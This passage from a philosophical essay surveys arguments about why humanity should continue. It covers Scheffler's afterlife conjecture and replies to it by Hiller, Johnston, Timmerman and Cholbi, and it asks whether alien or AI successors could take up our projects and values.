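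Attitudinal conservatism applies to anyone who values humanity. Scheffler (2018), in *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, holds that our existing attachments give us powerful reasons to want the chain of generations to continue. Many people love humanity, and the thought of its destruction distresses them as a threat to someone they love would. People also value beautiful singing, family celebrations and hilarious jokes, all of which would disappear with us. These smaller attachments don't require any view about what humanity is. They also explain why preserving the singing on recordings would not be enough. Handfield, in *A good exit*, imagines that we could save the contents of the Uffizi Gallery from the meteorite that kills everyone, but only if one person were kicked in the shins. He doubts that the paintings' survival, with nobody to see them, would justify even the kick.

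Greaves objects that such reasons mostly describe the fact that we care. Someone who is told that we should worry about future generations because we love humanity can still ask why we should love humanity. This is a fair objection to love taken alone, but Scheffler can answer it with his account of valuing, on which our attachments give us reasons only when their objects are worth valuing. He therefore needs something like Frick's first premise, and love then gives those who feel it a further reason. Without that premise, a last generation that had grown tired of humanity would have no reason to continue it. Fanciullo notes that Scheffler does recognise some reasons that come from humanity's value and do not depend on anyone's attachment.

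Object-affecting conservatism has the strictest condition. It applies only if survival would be good for *humanity*, as distinct from the people in it. The gentle extinction harms no individual, so any harm it does must be to humanity itself.

Handfield argues that a species gains nothing from lasting longer as such. He grants that a person might. Mozart died at thirty-five and Haydn lived to seventy-seven, and if their lives had held the same quantity of good things, we might still think Haydn's life was better because it was longer. Handfield asks us to compare two possible histories of our species. In one, a population the size of New York's exists for a short time, and in the other, a population the size of Swindon's lasts much longer. The same number of people live in both, and each person in one has a counterpart in the other whose life is neither better nor worse. Handfield sees no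 reason to prefer the longer history.

He is probably right about this pair, but to isolate duration he has taken away whatever would normally make a longer duration good. We want a friend to live another thirty years so that they can have more experiences, not so that the same ones can be spread over more time. Similarly, another ten thousand years could be good for humanity because of what humanity would do in that time, such as finding out whether there is life elsewhere or outgrowing war.

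A sceptic will say that whatever is good about those years is good for the people who live in them. There may be exceptions. If each generation lost all contact with the one before, as in Frick's case of the hatchlings, every individual could be as happy as people are now, but we would naturally say that something bad had happened to humanity. A college can also decline while its fellows get richer and happier. Object-affecting conservatism gives us a reason to have successors if these descriptions are literally true, and humanity therefore has a good of its own, but not if they are only a way of talking about people. Which is right is an open question, so this form of conservatism, which had the best support in the case of persons, gives less secure support in the case of humanity.

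### How much may change

Pugh and colleagues ask how far enhancement could change human beings before a conservative should object. They call a change *organic* if it respects existing value, and suggest that a change is not organic when it breaks our sense of shared heritage with the thing changed.

Pugh and colleagues think some large changes clearly give us no reason to mourn an earlier humanity. Average intelligence test scores have risen for generations, for example, and the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that violence has fallen over the course of history. But the philosopher Robert Sparrow raises the possibility that we might improve the human race by ensuring that all newborn children were girls. Pugh and colleagues think a conservative could reject this even if the outcome would be better, because it would break so sharply with the human form of life.

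Other enhancements could help to conserve what we value. Someone might take a drug to live thirty years longer and keep his mind from failing. Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson have argued that we should make people morally better by biological means, to reduce the growing risk that a small group will destroy the human race. If they are right that nothing else would work, a conservative may have to alter human nature to preserve humanity.

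The appeal to heritage may fail to detect slow change. If every generation altered its children a little, each might feel at home with its parents' way of life, even though the last would have almost nothing in common with the first. In *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, Davies describes a similar loss on a smaller scale. A young couple, deeply in love, go into politics, and over the years their marriage gradually becomes an arrangement for impressing voters. In the end, neither of them minds. Davies thinks that if they had foreseen this at the start, they would have had strong reason to resist it, because the extent of a change matters separately from its speed.

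If that is right about humanity, our remote ancestors would also have had some reason to resist becoming us. This is less absurd than it sounds, because they might have lost something of value, and their reason to resist could still have been much weaker than the reasons for changing. Davies treats all conservative reasons as pro tanto, and points out that the enhancements that would change us most may also bring the greatest benefits.

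He also explains how someone could sensibly stop seeking improvements. A person walking along an endless beach that gets slightly better with distance will never sit down and enjoy it if they always go on to the next stretch. It is reasonable to stop somewhere, even if the spot isn't special. This partly answers Bostrom and Ord, who are suspicious of anyone who cannot say why the present level of some quality is better than a slightly higher one. A conservative may care about having a settled way of life without thinking that ours is the best possible.

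Davies is responding to the philosopher Nicholas Agar, who holds that radical enhancement would cost us values that belong to our species. Agar's example is *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which emotionless "pod people" replace human beings. The pod people are content, but Agar thinks it would still be a mistake for a human being to become one. Davies agrees that most of us have reason to refuse, but he doesn't think the reason is about our species. A young radical who fears growing up to be a ruthless capitalist like her father has the same kind of reason to resist that change, although capitalists are human. And a person whose emotions had always been a torment might lose little by becoming a pod person.

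On Davies's account, the reason to resist such a change comes from what a person values, so it gives no guidance to somebody who would welcome the change. The account therefore could not replace Frick's argument, which is meant to apply to everyone, but it may describe more accurately why most people recoil from the pods.

### Survival, flourishing and control

Neither Frick nor Scheffler thinks bare survival is enough. Frick wants to ensure "not that humanity grimly soldiers on" but that it does well, and Scheffler wants future generations to live in conditions that help them flourish. This fits the idea of cherishing, since someone who cherishes a friend wants her to be happy as well as alive.

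As long as people's lives remained good, a decline in human achievement would be a poor reason for humanity to stop existing. Handfield suggests that once achievement has peaked, it might be better for the species to end than to slide into mediocrity. He quotes the philosopher Thomas Hurka on Muhammad Ali, whose career many people think would have been better without his last fights, against Larry Holmes and Trevor Berbick. But people who wish Ali had retired earlier do not wish he had died earlier. A long decline might spoil humanity's record, and we would have reason to prevent it if we could, but that does not mean humanity should end.

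Flourishing may also require humanity to run its own affairs. Suppose that AI systems keep billions of people safe, healthy and cheerful for a million years, but make all but the most trivial decisions for them. Humanity has survived, and it has done well if welfare is all that matters. But something is still badly wrong on Frick's grounds, because he values humanity partly for its capacities to reason and to respond to moral considerations, and these people have almost no serious occasion to use them. Someone who cherished humanity for these capacities would want it to use them, just as someone who cherished an orchestra would want it to play and not merely exist.

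The reason cannot require complete control, which humanity has never had. Plagues and droughts have shaped much of its history, and most people have had little say in how they were governed. A society also doesn't lose what is valuable about it by letting machines run the power grid. Frick's grounds support keeping enough control for people to decide together how to live, and to take decisions back from the machines if they change their minds.

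### When the reason runs out

Frick suggests that the reason to continue humanity would presumably be "outweighed or cancelled" if our more immediate descendants would have lives not worth living. Only an outweighed reason, though, leaves something to regret. If the last humans chose to have no children because any child would live in agony, they would surely still be sad that humanity was ending, so "outweighed" seems the better description.

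Handfield thinks that if our species lasts long enough, this choice is almost certain to arise. The Sun will become a red giant in about five billion years, and the Earth will be too hot to live on long before that. People might move to other stars, but those will burn out too, so a time will come when every future life would be wretched. On present evidence, he does not think nuclear war or climate change would bring us to that point, because later generations might recover and flourish.

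When the time does come, he predicts a conflict between what is best for the living and what is best overall. He divides a generation's wellbeing into the *private* goods it enjoys by itself and the *shared* goods it receives when later generations carry on its projects. If *n* is the number of generations there will ever be, then generation *i* has wellbeing

*wᵢ*(*n*) = *pᵢ* + *sᵢ*(*n*).

Suppose that the present generation has private goods worth 10, and that having successors would add 4. Each later generation would have private goods worth −6, because conditions have become harsh, and would also gain 4 from having successors. If the present generation is the last, total wellbeing is 10. If it has one generation of successors, its own wellbeing rises to 14, but the successors are at −6 and the total falls to 8. If the successors also continue, their own wellbeing rises from −6 to −2,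 but the total falls to 6. Every generation has a reason to continue, yet after ten generations of successors the total is −10.

Handfield doesn't assume that we can judge a population by adding up its wellbeing in this way. He needs only the weaker claim that it is better for people with sufficiently bad lives not to exist. He calls the reasons for continuing partial, although he allows that an impartial observer would also give some weight to the projects of the living. Cohen's reason for keeping what exists would also favour continuing, but Handfield expects the growing misery to outweigh it, since Cohen's reason does not get stronger with time. By Frick's own account, his reason would be outweighed too.

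The prediction assumes that people's lives will get worse as resources run down, but the population might shrink instead. A shrinking population could live well on what remained until the last few people died of old age, much as in the gentle extinction. That would take planning over many generations, and people would have to agree to it while their own lives were still good. Handfield fears that they will not see the need, because a generation that would lose so much by being the last has a motive to overlook the evidence that it should be the last.

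## Scheffler's argument that our lives depend on people after us

Handfield thinks that a generation benefits if later generations carry on its projects, but that this is only one good among others. Samuel Scheffler thinks far more depends on later generations. In lectures that became part of his book *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he argues that many things we care about now would matter less to us, or stop mattering, if we learned that nobody would live after us. Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, uses *collective afterlife* to mean the continued life of other people after one's death. He does not believe in personal survival after death, and his argument mainly concerns people who do not believe in it either. If he is right, we have a reason to want successors whether or not humanity has final value, because much of what we care about in our own lives depends on them.

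### Two ways for humanity to end

Suppose you know that you will live a normal lifespan, and that thirty days after your death a giant asteroid will destroy the Earth. Scheffler expects few of us to say that this doesn't matter because we will be dead by then. He thinks most people would feel "profound dismay" and might see less point in much of what they are doing.

The asteroid in this *doomsday scenario* also kills everyone you love who is still alive, and that alone would horrify you, even if the rest of humanity survived. Scheffler therefore turns to a second case, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), which is set in 2021, more than twenty-five years after the last known birth. In this *infertility scenario*, everyone already alive can expect a normal lifespan, but nobody will come after them. Like the gentle extinction, it involves no early deaths, but people have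 not chosen it and no AI civilisation carries on.

In the novel, suicides increase and most people sink into apathy. They lose interest even in sex, and the government opens pornography shops to keep desire alive in case fertility returns. Scheffler grants that a novelist has no special authority on how people would behave, but he finds the core of the story plausible. His *afterlife conjecture* is that people in an infertile world would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to pursue them and become emotionally detached from them.

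Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the "Afterlife"*, doubts that the story supports this. In the novel, people hoard goods because there will be no younger generation to look after them in old age, and the hoarding helps to break society down. In Alfonso Cuarón's film version (2006), a woman finally gives birth, but the factions go on fighting. Scheffler had considered the problem of old age and suggests imagining that robots will look after the last people. He finds it incredible that people could then face the end of humanity as calmly as they now face their own deaths. Hiller's observations are a good reason not to treat James's society as evidence, but readers can still ask how they would feel if the robots were reliable.

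### What would lose its point

Cancer research is the clearest case, because a cure may be decades away and most of its value would come from helping people over a long period. In an infertile world the researchers might run out of time, and even an immediate cure would be useful only until the last patients died. The same is true, to varying degrees, of earthquake engineering, political reform and protecting the environment. Efforts to keep a tradition or a nation going would certainly fail.

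Scheffler is surprised that people work so happily for goals they don't expect to see achieved, though not that they give up on goals they cannot reach. A cancer researcher may know that she will die before anyone finds a cure and not be discouraged, but she would be discouraged to learn that everyone else will die before then too.

Scholarship and art are harder to judge because they are usually meant for an audience, which would last for some decades under infertility. Scheffler imagines a historian who loses faith in his planned research on Bulgarian military history. We might think the historian is mistaken, or that he has discovered how much the value of his work depended on its place in a continuing human history.

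Scheffler suggests, tentatively, that if humanity were about to end, we might get less even from food, music and nature, whose enjoyment seems to need no future. We think of these as parts of a good life, and we may think of a life as having its place in a chain of generations. If the chain is about to end, we can't assume that an excellent meal would be as rewarding. This is the least convincing part of the conjecture. A small child enjoys strawberries without any conception of a human life as a whole. People in an infertile world might well enjoy their food less, as people in mourning do, but that would not show that food was no longer worth enjoying.

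Scheffler also allows some exceptions. People would still want relief from severe pain, and friendship would still matter, perhaps more than before, although friends might lose the other interests they usually share. Games are a different kind of exception. Building a hotel in Monopoly never had a point outside the game, so news of humanity's end does not make it pointless. But people might stop enjoying games if they play them as a rest from things that really matter.

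### Evidence about the conjecture

The afterlife conjecture is a prediction about human behaviour, and as Hiller says, we cannot establish it by imagination alone. Nobody can test it directly by making humanity infertile, so the evidence has to be indirect.

Some evidence comes from experiments that Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber published in 2019, with about 2,500 participants in Britain and the United States. Participants compared a world with no catastrophe, one in which a catastrophe kills 80 per cent of people, and one in which it kills everyone. Most thought extinction was the worst outcome, but fewer than a quarter thought the difference between losing 80 per cent and losing everyone was greater than the difference between losing nobody and losing 80 per cent. The share rose to nearly half when the catastrophe made people infertile instead of killing them, and to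 about three-quarters when extinction meant losing a very long and very good future.

Scheffler would expect the increase under infertility, since he chose that case, which involves no early deaths, because such deaths distract us from the loss of humanity. However, the participants were judging how bad an outcome would be, and someone could think extinction terrible and still continue with activities such as practising the piano.

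Other research seems to count against Scheffler. Hiller reports a consensus among environmental economists and psychologists that people heavily discount benefits to future generations, and he sees the same indifference in our response to climate change. But these studies mostly measure what people will give up for the future, whereas Scheffler's conjecture is about what they take for granted. People can depend on something without giving up anything for it, as they do with the air they breathe.

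Hiller also mentions research on *generativity*, psychologists' term for a concern for future generations that often deepens later in life, partly from a wish to leave something behind. This research fits the conjecture better, but a person can hope to leave a legacy without depending on it so much that she would despair if nobody were there to receive it.

### What the dismay reveals

Scheffler draws four conclusions about how we value things from our reaction to doomsday. We care about more than our own experiences, since the asteroid arrives after we die. We also care about more than the best overall consequences. The end of humanity would end torture and genocide as well as love and joy, but few people would weigh these against each other before deciding whether to be upset. We want the things we value to last, as he holds in his version of conservatism. And we want a personal connection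 with the future. If people who knew us or share our values are still alive, he writes, the future is "more like a party one had to leave early" than a gathering of strangers.

Cholbi (2015), in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, argues that people could lack all four of these features and still have as much reason to hope that humanity continues. Someone who thinks that only experiences matter could feel sorry for the last generation, who will see their projects fail and their friends die. But this explains little about the infertility case, because if the last people grieve that humanity is ending, they must already care about something besides their own experiences. Cholbi adds that death will deprive them of further good experiences, but death does that to everyone, and infertility makes nobody die sooner.

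Someone who thinks that only experiences matter has a better explanation available. Timmerman points out in *Doomsday Needn’t Be So Bad* that the world will contain far less good than we had reason to expect. He imagines that we have strong evidence that intelligent life will appear on a distant planet in 2030 and flourish for hundreds of millions of years. Then a black hole destroys the planet just before life begins. It would be fitting to feel sorry, even though the aliens have no connection with us and no existing person is worse off.

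This case also makes it harder to infer that we care about more than consequences. People may react without weighing the consequences because they assume that the future would be good on balance. Someone can be dismayed that a hospital has burned down before calculating anything and still be a consequentialist. Cholbi adds that if we had to decide whether to prevent extinction, we would certainly consider the consequences, including how well later generations would live.

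On wanting things to last, Cholbi observes that childhood may be a valuable stage of life, but that wanting to remain a child forever would be misguided. A consequentialist can want a tradition to continue because it does good in each generation, without thinking that its continuing is good in itself.

Not everyone wants a personal connection with the future. Cholbi borrows the philosopher Galen Strawson's description of *Episodics*, people who have little sense that the self they are now existed in the distant past or will exist in the distant future. They do not think of their lives as stories, so they do not need later generations to continue them. An Episodic could still want humanity to survive because the world would be better for it.

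Cholbi acknowledges that Scheffler says only that our reaction "suggests" or "supports" these features. He also notes that Scheffler seems to retreat on three of them when answering Seana Shiffrin, one of the book's commentators. Cholbi's examples show that dismay at extinction is weak evidence for the four features, though not that our values lack them. If people are upset only because so much value will be lost, learning that a value-equivalent AI will replace us should console them completely. If they also want their own traditions to last, their consolation would depend on what the AI did with those traditions.

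### Strangers and ourselves

Everyone now alive will die, but world leaders don't treat this as a crisis, and most people get on with their lives. Infertility would add only that nobody new comes into existence, yet Scheffler expects it to seem a catastrophe. He concludes that, in one important respect, the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival and that of the people we love. He means that our ability to find things worthwhile depends more on those strangers, not that we generally try harder to help them.

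Susan Wolf and Harry Frankfurt, whose comments appear in the same book, object to Scheffler's description of this as a limit to our egoism. Mark Johnston, who reports their objection in the Boston Review, agrees that such reasons are self-regarding. If a woman needs future people to exist so that she can go on finding her work worthwhile, she has a reason of her own to want them, much as she does to want a reliable electricity supply. Scheffler replied that the word "egoism" matters little to his argument. Our dependence on future people would still be remarkable and would still give us a reason to want successors.

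Johnston also doubts that something matters more to us just because other things depend on it. Without the Big Bang nobody could value anything, but it would be absurd to say that the Big Bang matters more to us than our children. Scheffler had anticipated such an objection. He argues that a mineral deficiency might make us lose interest in our work, but we would not regard the missing mineral as a reason why the work mattered less. We would regard the end of humanity as a reason, and we also care about humanity's future for itself. This shows that the future is more than a background condition like oxygen, but not that it matters more than the people we love.

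Johnston offers another explanation for why we are calmer about individual deaths. We know that the people we love are mortal, so our care for them already allows for their deaths at the end of a full life, but we don't think of humanity as having a normal lifespan. Scheffler considers the similar suggestion that infertility would shock people only because it upset their expectations. He thinks that people who had always known they were the last generation would probably lack confidence in their activities from the start. He may be right, but this is another guess about hypothetical people.

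Johnston says that to compare the two concerns fairly, we would have to make the deaths of our loved ones equally vivid. He imagines that everyone you care about is in a prison that a bomb will destroy in an hour. You can save them, but if you do, a device will wipe out humanity after they have lived out their lives. He thinks even this comparison is not quite fair, because a little goodwill towards each of the enormous number of future people might settle the matter. He therefore tries a case with more equal numbers, in which your people make up half of humanity and have become infertile, and sacrificing them would gain the other half only a few more generations. He does not know what he would choose in that case.

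Scheffler poses his own choice, in which you either die sooner and humanity survives you, or live longer as the only human being on Earth. He would choose the earlier death without hesitation. Many people would agree, but the longer life is also horribly lonely, and it begins with everyone else dying immediately. So we can learn little from the choice about how much we value people not yet born.

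Hiller identifies an error in the reasoning. A traveller crosses a desert with no water, carrying a dozen apples and a dozen oranges. Having both is worth 110 to her, having either alone is worth 100, and having neither is worth 0 because she will die. If she loses the apples first, she loses 10, and if she then loses the oranges, she loses 100. But the oranges are not ten times as important, since the figures would be reversed if she lost the oranges first. Similarly, we already lack an indefinitely long life, so losing future generations would leave us with neither. That might be catastrophic even if we would value our own indefinite survival more than theirs.

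Scheffler comes close to accepting this. He allows that people who expect to survive their own deaths might find the end of humanity less threatening. To be secure in finding our lives worthwhile, he says, we may need to believe in either a personal afterlife or a collective one. Either would be enough, as with the apples and oranges. Hiller's argument therefore defeats the claim that future strangers matter more to us than we do to ourselves, but not the claim Scheffler needs, which is that people who do not expect to survive death may still depend on others living after them.

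### Would people be right to lose heart?

Even if the afterlife conjecture is true, people in an infertile world could be making a mistake. Scheffler separates three claims:

- *Attitudinal dependence*: if we lost confidence in the collective afterlife, many things would matter less to us.
- *Justificatory dependence*: we have good reason to let those things matter to us only if there will be a collective afterlife.
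- *Evaluative dependence*: those things are in fact valuable only if there will be one.

The conjecture directly supports only attitudinal dependence. To show that we also tacitly accept the other claims, Scheffler imagines people who have lost heart because humanity is about to end. A powerful being offers either to restore humanity's future or to give them a drug that makes them falsely believe it has been restored. They would not regard these offers as equally good, so they must think the worth of their activities depends on what will actually happen, not just on what they believe.

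Scheffler admits that people who knew humanity was about to end could be wrong to think their work had become less valuable. He finds this implausible for cancer research, because its benefits really would be much smaller, but he is less certain about intellectual work. A historian's book might be as valuable as ever, even if the coming end of humanity gave her good reason to spend her time with her friends instead of writing it.

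Timmerman's best case against evaluative dependence is about an artist, Alice, who is carving an ice sculpture for a single evening. It will melt by dawn, nobody may photograph it, and the guests will not discuss it with anyone else. Halfway through, Alice learns that humanity has become infertile. The same people will see her sculpture and enjoy it just as much as she had expected, so it is hard to see why it should now be worth less. The tradition of sculpture will end, but Alice never expected this piece to contribute to it. Timmerman accepts that people will disagree about the case. If he is right, the point applies well beyond art, since cooks, nurses and bus drivers also do most of their work for people who are already alive.

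Johnston reaches a similar conclusion from the value of ordinary joy. Eating with friends, listening to music and making love are good in themselves, whether or not later generations exist. Helping people in distress now is valuable too. Wolf thinks that people could still find value in their lives together, and might feel a new solidarity because they all faced the same end. Frankfurt's comments suggest that even cancer research might keep some of its value, because it is difficult and takes ingenuity. That seems right, though a researcher who wanted to save lives would find this remaining value a poor substitute.

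These replies to justificatory dependence work for activities whose value lies in the present. People in an infertile world would be right to give up many long projects, but not everything. Scheffler can fairly say that those projects are a large part of some people's lives.

Timmerman responds that people could take up other projects. Suppose a young scientist reasonably expected her life to contain 100 units of value, with 30 coming from cancer research. If infertility reduces the value of the research to 5, she needs to find 25 elsewhere. Timmerman thinks most people could make up such losses, provided that society holds together and they learn of the infertility with many years left to live. Most jobs serve existing people, and there would be new work for therapists and for career advisers who could help people start again. Nobody would have to save resources for later generations, so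 people could freely burn fuel or water golf courses. There would also still be an enormous amount of poverty to relieve, and he says a donor with even a moderate disposable income can save hundreds of lives.

The argument from poverty is the most important of these. Much of the work against poverty relieves severe pain, which Scheffler himself agrees would still matter. This helps answer the worry that the argument may seem to beg the question, since saving a child's life is such a great good only if her life in a dying world will be worth living. A greater difficulty is that as the last generation shrinks, there will be fewer people to help and fewer able to help them. Timmerman accepts that the supply of worthwhile projects would shrink too. Compensation is therefore easiest for someone who is forty when births stop and hardest for the last people alive.

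Timmerman thinks people who had planned their lives around having children could find other things just as valuable and still be right to regret what they had lost. He compares them to the Griswolds, who study art history for years to prepare for a visit to the Louvre, which burns down the night before they can see it. They spend their holiday cycling and visiting Versailles instead, and have a better time than they would have had at the museum, but they are still right to be sorry about the Louvre.

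### If humanity will end anyway

In Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, nine-year-old Alvy Singer stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. His reaction is funny because the end is billions of years away. But if our activities depend on a human future to be worthwhile, and humanity cannot last for ever, Alvy's mistake is not obvious.

Johnston turns this into an objection. If human beings can live worthwhile lives only if some later human beings do, then the last generation cannot live worthwhile lives, because nobody comes after it. Then the generation before it cannot either, and so on back to the first human beings. Nobody's life could be worthwhile unless humanity continued forever. Johnston compares this to a Ponzi scheme, in which each investor's return depends on finding more investors.

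Johnston is unsure whether Scheffler accepts this premise. Scheffler may hold only that humanity must have a future of some kind. That would undermine the value of only the last generation's lives, since every earlier generation has successors. But Johnston doubts that anyone can comfortably hold only this weaker view. If the future consisted of Mafia-like families fighting across the galaxy, with no worthwhile lives among them, he would find it at least as demoralising as no future at all. He avoids the problem by denying that the value of our lives depends so heavily on the future, because joy is good even without one.

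A less drastic reply is that the value of our lives depends only partly on the people who come after us. Suppose that each generation's life contains 60 units of value that need no future, plus half of whatever value the next generation's life has. The last generation gets 60. The one before it gets 60 + 30 = 90, and the one before that gets 60 + 45 = 105. The figures approach 120 without reaching it, and a generation with ten more to come after it already has more than 119.9. The last generation therefore loses half of what it might have had, while Alvy loses almost nothing because so many generations come after him. These numbers are invented, but they show that lives can gain a great deal from later generations without all becoming worthless because humanity eventually ends.

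Scheffler's own answer is that we need humanity only to survive in good health for an indefinitely long time after our deaths, not forever. He isn't sure we have a reason for drawing the line there. He suspects we don't know how to fit billions of years into judgements we normally make on a much smaller scale. This may explain our calm, but it doesn't justify that calm, because someone with a better grasp of billions of years might then be right to despair. Partial dependence does justify it, since the distant end of humanity takes so little away from us.

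However, it also gives us little reason to care how long humanity lasts. In the example, a generation would gain less than a tenth of a unit if humanity survived for ten thousand more generations instead of ten. Johnston similarly points out that global warming might be acceptable from a purely self-regarding point of view, as long as the worst of it came after the next few generations. Each generation would have its own reason to want the next few, which might be enough to keep humanity going, but it would have little self-regarding reason to protect people who will live a thousand years later.

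## Whether those who come after us must be human

In both of Scheffler's scenarios, nobody comes after us, so the dismay he describes might be about losing human successors in particular or about having no successors at all. To find out which, we can change the infertility case. Births still stop, but people learn that capable and decent beings of another kind will take over the farms, laboratories, temples and concert halls as the last humans grow old. How much of people's confidence in their activities would return?

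In *Is It Future Generations That Are Important?*, Crocker (2021) imagines aliens crash-landing on Earth when the youngest people in P. D. James's novel are in their seventies. The aliens had little culture to occupy them on their long voyage and don't expect to see their own kind again, so they take up ours with enthusiasm. They argue with the old people about whether Hamlet was really mad, and one of them helps a man add to his collection of beer bottle caps. Crocker thinks the last human beings might still regret the end of their species, but not as much as if human culture were ending too.

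He also describes the reverse case, in which aliens kidnap the residents of Kathmandu and raise their descendants in total ignorance of everything anyone on Earth has made or thought. The descendants are as human as we are, and we might want to send them parcels out of kindness. But they would not share our projects or hopes, and nothing we cared about would continue through them. If Crocker is right about both cases, much of our confidence depends on our culture surviving, and less on our species surviving.

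Crocker's aliens are plainly conscious. He thinks that if our successors were AI systems instead, our reaction would depend almost entirely on whether we believed machines could be conscious. That seems too simple, because our activities depend on future people in several ways, and consciousness matters more to some of these kinds of dependence than to others.

### What a successor would have to do

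The value of cancer research depends largely on there being future people who can get cancer. Crocker's aliens might admire the research, but they couldn't use it unless their bodies happened to be like ours or they wanted to treat dogs with cancer. Other work would keep more of its value. A bridge that withstands earthquakes is as useful to an alien who walks across it as to us. So to benefit from our work, a successor must have the needs that the work serves, and its life must be able to go well or badly. It is disputed whether an AI could meet the second condition without being conscious.

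A mathematician who has proved half of a theorem needs somebody to prove the rest. That successor doesn't need human ancestors or a body like hers. If she only wants the theorem settled, an unconscious machine would do. But she may want somebody to understand *why* it is true, and then a proof that nobody could follow would disappoint her.

Altshuler (2020), in *The Significance of Future Generations*, finds another condition for successors in the work of Simone de Beauvoir. She held that whatever we achieve is only a "point of departure" for others, and that anyone who takes on a project is counting on the possibility that other free people will take it further. Those people may refuse, or take it in a direction we would have hated. On this view, a machine built to complete whatever human beings left unfinished would not be a proper heir to the mathematician, because it would not have freely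 chosen to take up her theorem. Successors who were free to ignore her work would be better heirs, even though they might ignore it.

A religious rite needs participants who mean it. An actor who says the words of a marriage service on stage does not marry anyone, and a machine that recited a liturgy without understanding it would only be replaying it. Human descent may matter less, since many religions accept converts, but the people who practise a religion would have to decide whether an alien or an AI could convert.

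It would help if the successors arrived in time for believers to teach them. Altshuler argues that we can accept great changes in our descendants as long as each stage grows out of the one before. If our culture died out and an unconnected one replaced it, he thinks this would look very much like doomsday, even if the new people were human. Crocker's aliens have this connection, because they discuss *Hamlet* with people who grew up with it. If they had landed a thousand years later and pieced the rite together from books, they would at best have revived it.

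We may also want future people to remember us. In *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, Altshuler cites Robert Nozick's observation that people want to leave traces of themselves, but not traces like hair samples and nail clippings. People want others to know what they did and to see in it something about who they were. A successor could remember us in this way only if it understood human lives fairly well. But an AI that had read a woman's letters might know her better than her great-great-grandchildren would, since they may not know her name.

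A family name is a harder case, because it is passed on by birth, marriage or adoption, which beings of another kind would presumably take no part in. Someone whose hopes depended on the name surviving would get no comfort from the aliens. However, surnames die out all the time while humanity continues, and nobody regards this as a catastrophe. Scheffler gives no importance to particular lines of descent, and Crocker doubts that he would be much less interested in the people of the distant future if none of them were descended from him. The loss of family names therefore cannot explain why people in an infertile world would lose heart.

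Finally, we may want our successors to be human because we are attached to humanity. Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, argues that our concern about extinction comes from our attachment to humanity's future, not from our contribution to it. If that is right, aliens who made use of everything we left behind would not make up for the main loss. People might become attached to the aliens too, perhaps more than to humans in the distant future. But just as a new friend does not replace an old one, affection for the aliens would not replace a love of humanity.

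These are guesses about how people would feel, like Scheffler's own conjecture. They suggest that confidence would mostly return in mathematics, science and scholarship, but hardly at all in human medicine. In music and cooking, that would depend on whether the successors could hear and taste.

### Things we value and valuing itself

In *Preserving the Valued or Preserving Valuing?*, her commentary on *Death and the Afterlife*, Shiffrin offers a different explanation of why doomsday would upset us. According to a reader's notes on the commentary (2014), she thinks we would be dismayed by the loss of the human practice of valuing, not by the destruction of valuable projects.

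We can separate these two losses by imagining two kinds of successor. The Curators preserve everything we value, including our paintings and symphonies, but nothing matters to them. The Strangers let our paintings rot and forget our music, but they love, quarrel over and mourn things of their own.

On Scheffler's account of valuing, the Curators do not value anything. A person who values a painting sees reasons to preserve it, but is also open to feelings about it, such as distress if someone damages it, and regards those feelings as deserved. A machine with no feelings could look after the painting forever without valuing it. If feelings require consciousness, Crocker is right that consciousness is essential here.

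Most of us would probably find the Strangers less bleak than the Curators, which supports Shiffrin. So does how much human values have already changed. Few people today share the main concerns of a monk who spent his life copying manuscripts in 1200, but he would have been wrong to think that our existence was no better than the end of the world. Johnston's reaction to the galactic Mafia families supports the same conclusion, and in the Boston Review he reacts similarly to a future in which humans do nothing but take part in reality shows.

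But the Strangers would give a composer little reason to finish her quartet, because she needs people who will listen to it, and the Strangers would love something else. So Shiffrin's suggestion does more to explain why the end of humanity seems terrible than why particular activities would lose their point.

It also matters whether she means valuing in general or the human practice of valuing, which has its own history. The Strangers would continue valuing in general but not the human practice. Crocker's aliens would arguably continue both, since they learned from human beings what to care about and how to argue about it.

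### Four reasons for concern

In *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, Scheffler distinguishes four kinds of reasons that our attachments give us for wanting human generations to continue and do well.

- *Reasons of love*: we love humanity and want it to survive.
- *Reasons of interest*: many of our activities are worth more if people live long after us.
- *Reasons of valuation*: we want the things we value to last, and for this there must be people who go on valuing them.
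- *Reasons of reciprocity*: we depend on future people for much of the value in our lives, so we have reason to add something of value to theirs.

Reasons of love are about human beings. Scheffler quotes the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who had a "strong, personal, unprincipled" preference for the continuation of human life. Bennett wanted there to be animals descended from members of his own species, not merely animals that fitted some biological or psychological description.

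Scheffler states the other three kinds of reason in terms of humanity too, but they depend on what future people do, not on their species. Reasons of interest apply to any successors who can use or continue our work, and reasons of valuation apply to any who can value what we value. Reasons of reciprocity would apply to the aliens as well. If Bob can go on enjoying his collection only because an alien will look after it when he is dead, he has some reason to benefit the alien in return. He could benefit an AI only if something could be good for it.

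This may interpret reasons of valuation too broadly, because some of the things we value are parts of human life. A successor could go on telling our jokes, but it couldn't continue our family celebrations without having families. If people value growing up, having children and growing old together, a successor that admires these things but does none of them can't preserve what those people value.

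Scheffler also says that what matters to us is a chain of generations, each related to the one before in "familiar ways", by which he means more than biological descent. Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, interprets him as saying that we are attached to a form of life with a particular culture and history.

Crocker doubts that even love requires the familiar connection. If scientists cloned people from Egyptian mummies, those people would have come to exist in a wholly unfamiliar way, but we could still love them as fellow human beings. He thinks Scheffler's other three reasons depend on culture instead. The kidnapped people of Kathmandu give us reasons of love but perhaps none of the other three, which the aliens give us even without love of our species.

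Crocker admits Scheffler could reply that he was writing about probable futures, not science fiction. But as long as human beings are the only likely successors, we need an unlikely case to tell whether we want human beings or only someone to carry on.

### Surviving through others

In *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, Altshuler accepts that many of our projects depend on people living after us, and asks why those people matter to us. He answers that we want to survive death ourselves.

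Altshuler begins with Scheffler's observation that we are calmer about our own deaths than we would be about the end of humanity. He thinks this comparison is unfair, because we have always known that we will die and have chosen our projects accordingly. He thinks we should be compared with people who have always been immortal and suddenly find that they are not. One may be sailing round the universe to find out whether it is infinite, and another recording the death of every star. Their projects would collapse too. Because we are mortal, we choose projects that other people can continue, which is why we depend on those people.

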